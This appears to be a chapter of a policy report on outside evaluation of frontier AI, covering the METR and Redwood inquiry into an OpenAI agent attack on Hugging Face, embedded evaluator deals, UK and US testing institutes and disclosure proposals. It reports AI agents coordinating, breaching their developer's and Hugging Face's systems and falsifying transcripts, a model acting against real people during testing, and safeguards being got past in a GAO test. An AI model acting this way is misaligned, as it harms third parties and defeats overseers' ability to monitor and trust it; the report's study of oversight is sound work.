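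### How independent was the inquiry?

Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about the investigation's terms in comments on a copy of the summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One reader was glad that OpenAI had allowed an investigation but thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. The reader did not understand why the investigation had left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and objected to using a model involved in the attack to analyse it.

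Another reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it directly and could also withhold access, free computing and future invitations if it disliked the result. This reader praised the investigators' work but criticized OpenAI, which they thought had received the publicity benefits of an independent inquiry without submitting to one. They proposed giving investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, has to the companies it examines, with legislation to compel it if developers refused.

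A third criticism, from one reader, was that METR and Redwood should have asked for a wider scope once they learned that the agents had begun to coordinate before the period under review, and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. One reply pointed out that the report states that root causes were out of scope. That answers a charge that the investigators hid this limit, but it does not settle whether they should have accepted the terms.

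Other readers defended the inquiry. One noted that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first data proved inadequate. Another thought the report, despite its limits, was much better than having only the company's version. The investigators say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", and they thank OpenAI's staff for their time and candour. They had talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, and they valued being involved while the company was still working out what had happened.

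OpenAI's own report accurately describes the scope of the work as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI post for a wider audience, acknowledges that the company's models compromised parts of its own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

It goes too far to say that OpenAI had editorial control, if that means the company decided the report's conclusions. The investigators contradict OpenAI on the purpose of the attack and report falsified records that are hard to reconcile with the company's reassurance about its logs. They also detail the limits of their evidence, including some that reflect poorly on the arrangement. A company with full control would probably have removed at least some of this.

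The concern about dependence is more persuasive. An investigator who hopes to return has a reason to accept a narrow scope and be polite about it, even if nobody makes a threat. METR and Redwood had some influence, since refusing or withdrawing would have embarrassed OpenAI when it needed to restore trust. But if they had walked away, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account, and would not have learned how many transcripts contained false entries. That makes accepting reasonable for a first inquiry, but it also weakens their bargaining position, because a developer knows they will prefer limited access to none.

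### Control without a veto

Vetoing the publication of a finished report can cause a scandal if anyone learns of it. Restricting the scope of an investigation prevents findings from being made in the first place. If nobody is allowed to investigate how training produced the agents' behaviour, the company has no finding on that subject to suppress. Such a restriction doesn't require bad faith on either side. OpenAI could reasonably want a quick answer to a few questions during an emergency, or want to protect its training methods from rivals.

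Materiality statements do little against this kind of control, because reviewers can judge the importance only of material they have seen. METR and Redwood could tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions about the message board, but not whether transcripts from May or experiments with the main model would have changed those conclusions.

Reviewers can disclose the limits of a review, as METR did by publishing its preferred questions before the agreement and later listing those OpenAI had excluded. The random sample of messages was more powerful because it revealed missing data and gave the investigators a specific reason to ask for more. That check worked only because OpenAI had supplied about 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than the transcripts it had first selected. A reviewer who receives only the developer's selection has nothing to compare it with, so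 an access agreement should include some complete record, such as a log of every test run, from which the reviewer can draw its own sample.

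## Plans for permanent outside reviewers

METR negotiated separate terms with each company for its review of Anthropic and its investigation of OpenAI. During 2026, researchers proposed permanent arrangements that would let outsiders follow a developer's work from one model to the next. By the autumn, the heads of both companies had promised to host such reviewers, and much of the negotiation that followed was about who would control what the reviewers published.

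### Audits of a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that private auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security. The proposal is based on financial auditing, in which an outsider reads confidential records and publishes a conclusion that investors can rely on.

An auditor would check whether the company's statements are true and whether its systems and practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. If a developer claimed that a model had not reached a biology threshold, for example, the auditor could ask whether the scores were accurate and the tests good enough to support the claim. That might require access to the model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such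 as addiction to AI. They would extend to the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they examine all the relevant systems, processes and risks. At the highest, AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and let them rely less on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

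A report would state the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full text, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Conclusions would lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them stopped being true. This suits capability findings, which go out of date quickly. In the paper's executive summary, "auditors and companies" can publish redacted versions, but the summary includes no rule for resolving disagreements between them about what to redact.

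The paper also proposes a body that would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that might win auditing work, including METR and Apollo Research, so they too have a stake in the plan.

### The chief executives' promises

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals or a law. The promise was the first step in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued for slowing how fast companies improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They would also report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models.

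Amodei named METR as an example of an outside evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. But Amodei wrote that it could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable.

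OpenAI's Sam Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and wrote "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

On 29 September, Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that Trump has called "morally binding". The accord included independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but contained no rules for conducting the reviews.

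Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. In a public letter, evaluators also set minimum conditions and asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

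The companies' position in private talks was less generous than their public one. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

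Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only its usual right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports. The anonymous claims are hard to check, but Reuters saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator's freedom under such terms depends on how "confidential" is defined.

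### What the public would read

Charnock and colleagues consider four levels of disclosure, from no information to a detailed report. To illustrate how these differ, suppose a developer halves the computing power behind its bioweapon classifier to save money. For six weeks, the classifier misses 20% of dangerous requests instead of the usual 5%. Embedded reviewers discover this, and the developer fixes the classifier before the reviewers publish.

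| Level of disclosure | What the public might read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | That a review took place |
| A statement that the review occurred | Outside reviewers assessed the company's safeguards this quarter | Whether they found a problem |
| A summary report | A biology safeguard was too weak for a time, and the company has repaired it | How weak it was, for how long and why |
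| A detailed report | The miss rates, the six weeks, the decision to save money and the reviewers' methods | Whatever the company has redacted |

A bare statement could mislead, since many readers would take it to mean that the reviewers were satisfied. A summary is more useful, but readers would have to trust the reviewers' sense of proportion, because they couldn't tell a brief lapse from a serious one themselves.

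The paper recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly. Each would give the scope, the findings with their evidence, the main limitations, and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company would see the report first and could redact narrowly defined categories of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions were material to the conclusions. The company would then publish a response, with a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted.

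The argument for such frequent reports is that AI changes fast, so an annual review could describe models and safeguards that the company had already replaced. A fixed timetable also stops either side from picking a convenient date, and readers notice if a report fails to appear. Charnock and colleagues accept, however, that assessments may slow or displace other work, and that developers may fear the legal and reputational consequences of what evaluators uncover. They suggest contract templates, dedicated liaison staff and agreed procedures for publication, redaction and legally compelled disclosure.

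An exit clause that let the developer block publication would undo much of this. Its effect depends on whether the public knows about the review. The earlier example of a company hiding unfavourable findings can be extended to include the chance that no review took place. If there is a 50% chance that a review took place and reviews can remain secret, the company gains by blocking the worst 41% of reports, because readers cannot distinguish a blocked report from a review that never happened. If the chance is 90%, it blocks the worst 24%. Announcing every review would let readers notice a missing report, but they still wouldn't know whether the problem was a weak classifier or a model that could design a virus.

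A developer can also benefit from an exit clause without using it, because evaluators who know the company can stop a report have a reason to soften it. Something similar happened at OpenAI even without a known veto. According to The Indian Express, METR and Redwood said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

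The case for a temporary veto is that a company may refuse to admit an unfamiliar evaluator without one. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
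- The second tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators may publicly challenge.
- The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

Anthropic held a veto over METR's reviews in the spring but had given it up by October, which suggests that evaluators can move up from the first tier. But SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier, so the company keeps its strongest control over the reviewer of some of its most important capability findings. That control is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own list of what evaluators need, which includes the freedom to publish without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

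Publication alone may not get a problem fixed, and some findings are too dangerous to publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely affect development decisions. Charnock and colleagues list four options for escalating concerns: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, and a government body. They want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators would take particularly serious cases to government if everything else had failed.

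In the classifier example, a senior employee could order the repair within hours. If that person had approved the saving, the reviewers would need to reach the board. But directors have duties to the company, which might lose money from disclosure, so escalating inside the company works better for getting a safeguard repaired than for deciding what the public should know.

### When a finding is embarrassing and commercially sensitive

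Amodei's rule works well for most of the invented finding. The developer has repaired the classifier, so the old miss rates would give an attacker little help. They also reveal no trade secret, and a developer that removed them would be hiding an unfavourable result. But it could reasonably remove the exact amount of computing power, because rivals could use that figure to estimate what the developer spends on each request.

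The difficulty is whether to publish the company's reason for weakening a bioweapon safeguard, which was to save money. This reason is the most embarrassing part of the finding, but it would also reveal something about the company's costs to rivals, so the company could truthfully call it commercially sensitive. The reviewers could reply, also truthfully, that without it readers would think the lapse was a technical accident.

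The rule forbids cuts made *merely* because a finding is unfavourable, so a company can comply by having one other legitimate reason for the cut. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason motivated the company, so a more workable test would be whether the reviewers can state the finding without the sensitive detail. Here they can, because "the company weakened the safeguard to reduce costs" contains no figure.

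Someone would still have to apply that test. If METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the passage fell into one of the agreed categories, METR could object publicly under its October terms but could not release the passage on its own authority. Under Charnock and colleagues' plan, the evaluators could take an unresolved dispute to the board or another oversight body. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better choice than the executives whose decision was disputed. But a fully independent ruling would have to come from someone outside both organisations who could read the passage, such as an arbitrator named in the contract or a government body.

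METR's November report on how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research is the closest real case. Mowshowitz summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on his blog thezvi. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

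Anthropic left these alarming conclusions in the report but removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR told readers that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the cuts removed the evidence a sceptic would most want to examine. The conclusions could also attract investors, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic would have regarded them as unfavourable.

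Publishing the conclusions still allowed an outsider to publicly question how Anthropic applied its own policy, although readers could not check all the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to explain what the records mean. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published their accounts of what had happened, and two linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators.

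KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak, who had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood's inquiry, wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but only orally and without details.

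Korbak believed the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the inbox for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

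OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement about a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers, and was finalising contracts with assessors. METR declined to comment.

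Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is right, because OpenAI keeps the details of employment matters private. But OpenAI's statement to NPR suggests that communication with evaluators was at least part of its complaint. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who do not know exactly what OpenAI objected to have good reason to say less to evaluators in future.

Written rules could reduce that fear. Anthropic tells its staff that, outside the restricted categories, they may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff.

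OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), handles staff conversations more cautiously. Apollo cannot publish information from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from a report based on one employee's mistake. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI may be able to guess who supplied the information, which could discourage employees from speaking to Apollo.

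### What the companies had agreed by December

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR for an embedded team of six. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the same week California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

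| Developer | Evaluator | Subject of the work | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; no veto; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour | Access and reporting still under discussion in October |
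| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; redaction of confidential information |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Part of a first phase, with reports to follow |
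| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR appears on both companies' lists, so evidently neither company had adopted a strict ban on an organisation working for two developers at once, though a ban could still apply to individual staff.

OpenAI gives evaluators access to some of its internal resources based on "what each evaluation needs". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He thinks the Goodfire agreement looks much like contract work. Evaluators who have access only to selected material can answer the agreed questions but may never come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

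Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these limits openly. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". Apollo considers it essential that it can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is close to Amodei's rule, and the same dispute could arise when a finding is both unfavourable and confidential.

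There were fewer published results than agreements. SecureBio had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and METR its redacted analysis of Anthropic's research. As of late November, the reports from OpenAI's first phase had not appeared. Apollo's four-month pilot would run until about March 2027 if work began when Apollo announced it. OpenAI's first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Its announced subjects did not include a separate check on whether OpenAI's models can help someone make a biological weapon.

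Mowshowitz judged in his December post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that neither company was providing the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because each had intellectual property to protect. In his new essay, Amodei proposed writing embedded evaluators into federal law as one of five minimum elements. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

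## Government testing institutes and what they publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before release. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get inside access only if a developer grants it. A government could in principle require access, and its staff can also work with classified information. So far, both institutes have relied on agreements with the companies, and they have published only part of what they know.

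### How the institutes get access

AISI is part of the UK's science and technology department. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI also agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists what a good test requires. AISI needs a helpful-only version of the model and the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further. It also wants regular discussions with the company's own testers, and their results for comparison. In return, AISI uses code names for each company and exercise, and restricts information to named staff who need it.

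AISI writes and approves its experiments before it receives a model. It also drafts the report in advance, including the kinds of headline statement it expects to make. This makes it harder for either side to change the test after seeing an awkward result. But the developer controls when the model arrives. AISI's automated tests take a few days, but its most thorough tests can take several weeks, so a late handover can limit what it finds.

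The American arrangements are similar. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so this brought the number of participating developers to five. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

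The announcement gives no terms for publication, so it does not tell outsiders whether a developer may read, cut or block a CAISI report.

AISI's general publication policy also leaves open who decides what is proprietary. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that AISI will keep its methods confidential and aim to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. AISI later explained in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that it could not release everything because results often contain sensitive material. If the developer decides what is proprietary, it has something close to a right to redact the results. If AISI decides, the developer has less control than Anthropic or OpenAI had over METR's reports.

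AISI shares more with some organisations than it publishes. Its findings feed into its work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But AISI is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so a developer may release a model even after an alarming result.

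### The reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

AISI published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had decided against a general release, so the public could read a government assessment before ordinary customers could use the model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

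AISI could not tell from these results whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second exercise, which involved industrial systems, although it got stuck on the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial part.

AISI published this report during the argument over whether Anthropic was exaggerating. The report supported the claim that the model was a clear advance but did not use Anthropic's strongest language. It included success rates and a general description of the exercises but no account of the model's techniques, which would have helped attackers more than readers. AISI did not mention whether Anthropic had seen the text beforehand.

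OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and wrote in the model's system card that it met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software the target relies on.

A broader finding followed on 1 December, almost three months after the release. AISI had built a simulated company network with much stronger defences than the one it used for Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

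The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The delay therefore does not mean that AISI held back a finished result. Still, anyone deciding in September whether to trust OpenAI's Critical rating lacked this evidence.

AISI published many reasons to interpret the results cautiously. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. However, the models could have performed better with a larger budget or a human guide.

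AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". The second phrase could mean that the test did not reach the limit of the models' abilities, or that AISI knows more than it published. A short statement on whether AISI left out any significant results would settle this, as METR's materiality statements do for redactions. AISI's general policies also do not explain what right, if any, OpenAI had to comment on the text or cut it.

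The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, published advice alongside the report and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A private evaluator could publish the same result but would find it harder to coordinate publication with official advice.

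### When the government learns more than the public

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a system for routinely giving governments more information than the public receives. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, including Kolt at the time of the research.

The proposed system would send different information to different recipients. Developers would report training methods, data, computing power and planned uses only to government. They would share evidence of dangerous capabilities, safety incidents and safeguards with government, other developers and vetted experts. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own. Within government, a report on biological weapons might go to one specialist agency instead of every participating body.

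*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a central coordinator. People who find a dangerous capability, whether or not they work for the developer, would report it to the coordinator, which would pass important reports to "defenders", the organisations able to study the threat or prepare for it.

Suppose a developer discovers a month before release that its new model can help a novice complete a difficult step in producing a known pathogen. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells the others.

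| Who learns of the finding | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | All results and transcripts | Delay the release or strengthen the safeguards |
| A government biosecurity agency | The results, the safeguards and details of training | Run classified tests, warn laboratories or propose new rules |
| Other participating developers | The results and safeguards, possibly without the developer's name | Test their own models for the same ability |
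| Vetted experts | Much the same as the other developers | Advise the government and the companies |
| The public | Nothing through the scheme itself | Rely on what the developer or the government chooses to publish |

Kolt and colleagues do not settle when developers should report, which might be a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model crosses a threshold. They also set no date for telling the public, so a developer could release the model and describe the findings however it chose in the system card. The agency would know if the card was misleading, but the proposal does not require it to say so publicly. Requiring the government to publish at least the threshold judgement by the release date would close this gap at little risk.

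The categories are also hard to apply. In the paper's biology list, tests of a model's general skill in biology go only to government, while tests of its ability to cause biological harm also go to rivals and experts. The example finding could fit either description. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap but don't draw an exact line between them, so someone would have to decide each case.

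A duty to report could also discourage rigorous tests. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report and punishing those that misreport. Removing a developer's name from reports shared with rivals could protect its reputation, although readers might still identify the developer from the tests.

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a test of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. All four refused at first, but each produced a viable attack plan after investigators got around its safeguards. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, the GAO withheld its prompts and some details of the plans, and labelled the products A to D, so the public cannot tell which results belong to which product.

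Although withholding the prompts protects the public, leaving out the names mainly protects the companies, because customers cannot choose a safer product and no company has to answer for its own result. The GAO's test has one advantage over AISI's in that it used ordinary consumer versions, which anyone can test without the developer's permission.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A government can quickly limit what its testing institute says publicly, as the US did with CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. After CAISI announced its new agreements in May, officials told it to take the announcement down.

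On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It gave tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). It also created a period for government review before a model's wider release. An earlier draft had set this period at 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but the final period was shorter.

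The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models privately. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. Some of them thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing.

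Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its research helps American developers. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, demanded an explanation by 1 September for the halt, the leadership changes and the missing documents. He also complained that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content (Khanna, 2026).

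The secrecy then extended from the results to the evaluation rules. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not release it. The group Protect Democracy requested the document under freedom-of-information law and sued for it. The government returned 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

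By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent head and was still not publishing. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

### Governments' own interests

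Kolt and colleagues write that a government body receiving sensitive findings needs secure information handling, technical skill, the resources and authority to respond, and independence. AISI and CAISI have shown technical skill, and governments already have systems for protecting secrets, but independence is harder to achieve.

Government institutes do not need to sell their services to developers, but those without legal powers still need developers' goodwill, because they could lose early access to the next model after a harsh report. AISI is particularly exposed to this risk because most frontier developers are American. But this may also help AISI, since an unflattering report about a foreign company does the British government little harm at home.

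Governments also want to use what they test. OpenAI gave the full version of GPT-6 Astra first to a small group that included the US government, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The NSA, which received a role under the June order, has the same mixed interests here as in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. But secrecy matters more to it for some parts of a finding than for others. An agency can keep using a model after the public learns that it is good at hacking, but it can't keep using a particular flaw the model has found once the software's maker repairs it. An agency's wish for secrecy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the headline result.

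The evidence on national favouritism is mixed. In July, while CAISI could not publish its own reports, AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capabilities, which suited both American companies and their government. But CAISI did not release the findings on Chinese content manipulation that Khanna wanted, although those would have suited the same companies and government. The halt in CAISI's publishing looks more like a dispute over who controls information than an attempt to promote American products.

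Political pressure is the best-documented problem. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argued that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget. The article reports no case in which an official changed a finding, but the White House could stop publication altogether and did so. Anthropic had the same power over METR's reviews but did not use it.

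A government tester can also have its own failures to hide. On 28 July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI disclosed this itself. In October AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was responsible for most of the actions, had taken them. The disclosure and the analysis are good evidence that AISI is candid. The contrast with CAISI suggests that a tester's independence depends less on whether it is public or private than on whether anyone can order it to be silent.

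### The dispute over mandatory testing

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing, backed by a power to block deployment. Such a power would end the institutes' dependence on developers' goodwill. It would also make each finding more consequential, so developers would have more reason to lobby the tester and officials more reason to interfere.

Advisers with the opposing view in the administration, such as the venture capitalist David Sacks, warned that excessive testing by any agency could slow deployment and hinder innovation. OpenAI took a position between the two and asked for CAISI to receive more resources and responsibilities. In September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the White House accord.

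By December the administration's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

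A regulator with the power to block a model could refuse approval, or grant it after the developer made changes, without telling the public what its tests had found. If Congress wants the findings published, the law will have to require publication and protect the regulator from orders to stay silent.

Any of these bills would have to get past the president. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, including protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of AI incidents to Congress.

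## What the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require

Congress was still debating federal rules at the end of 2026, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had already passed laws on what frontier developers must disclose. Under each law, the developer writes the first public account of a capability finding. The laws differ in how much the authorities see, and only those of Illinois and the EU call for an outsider to check the developer's work.

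### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

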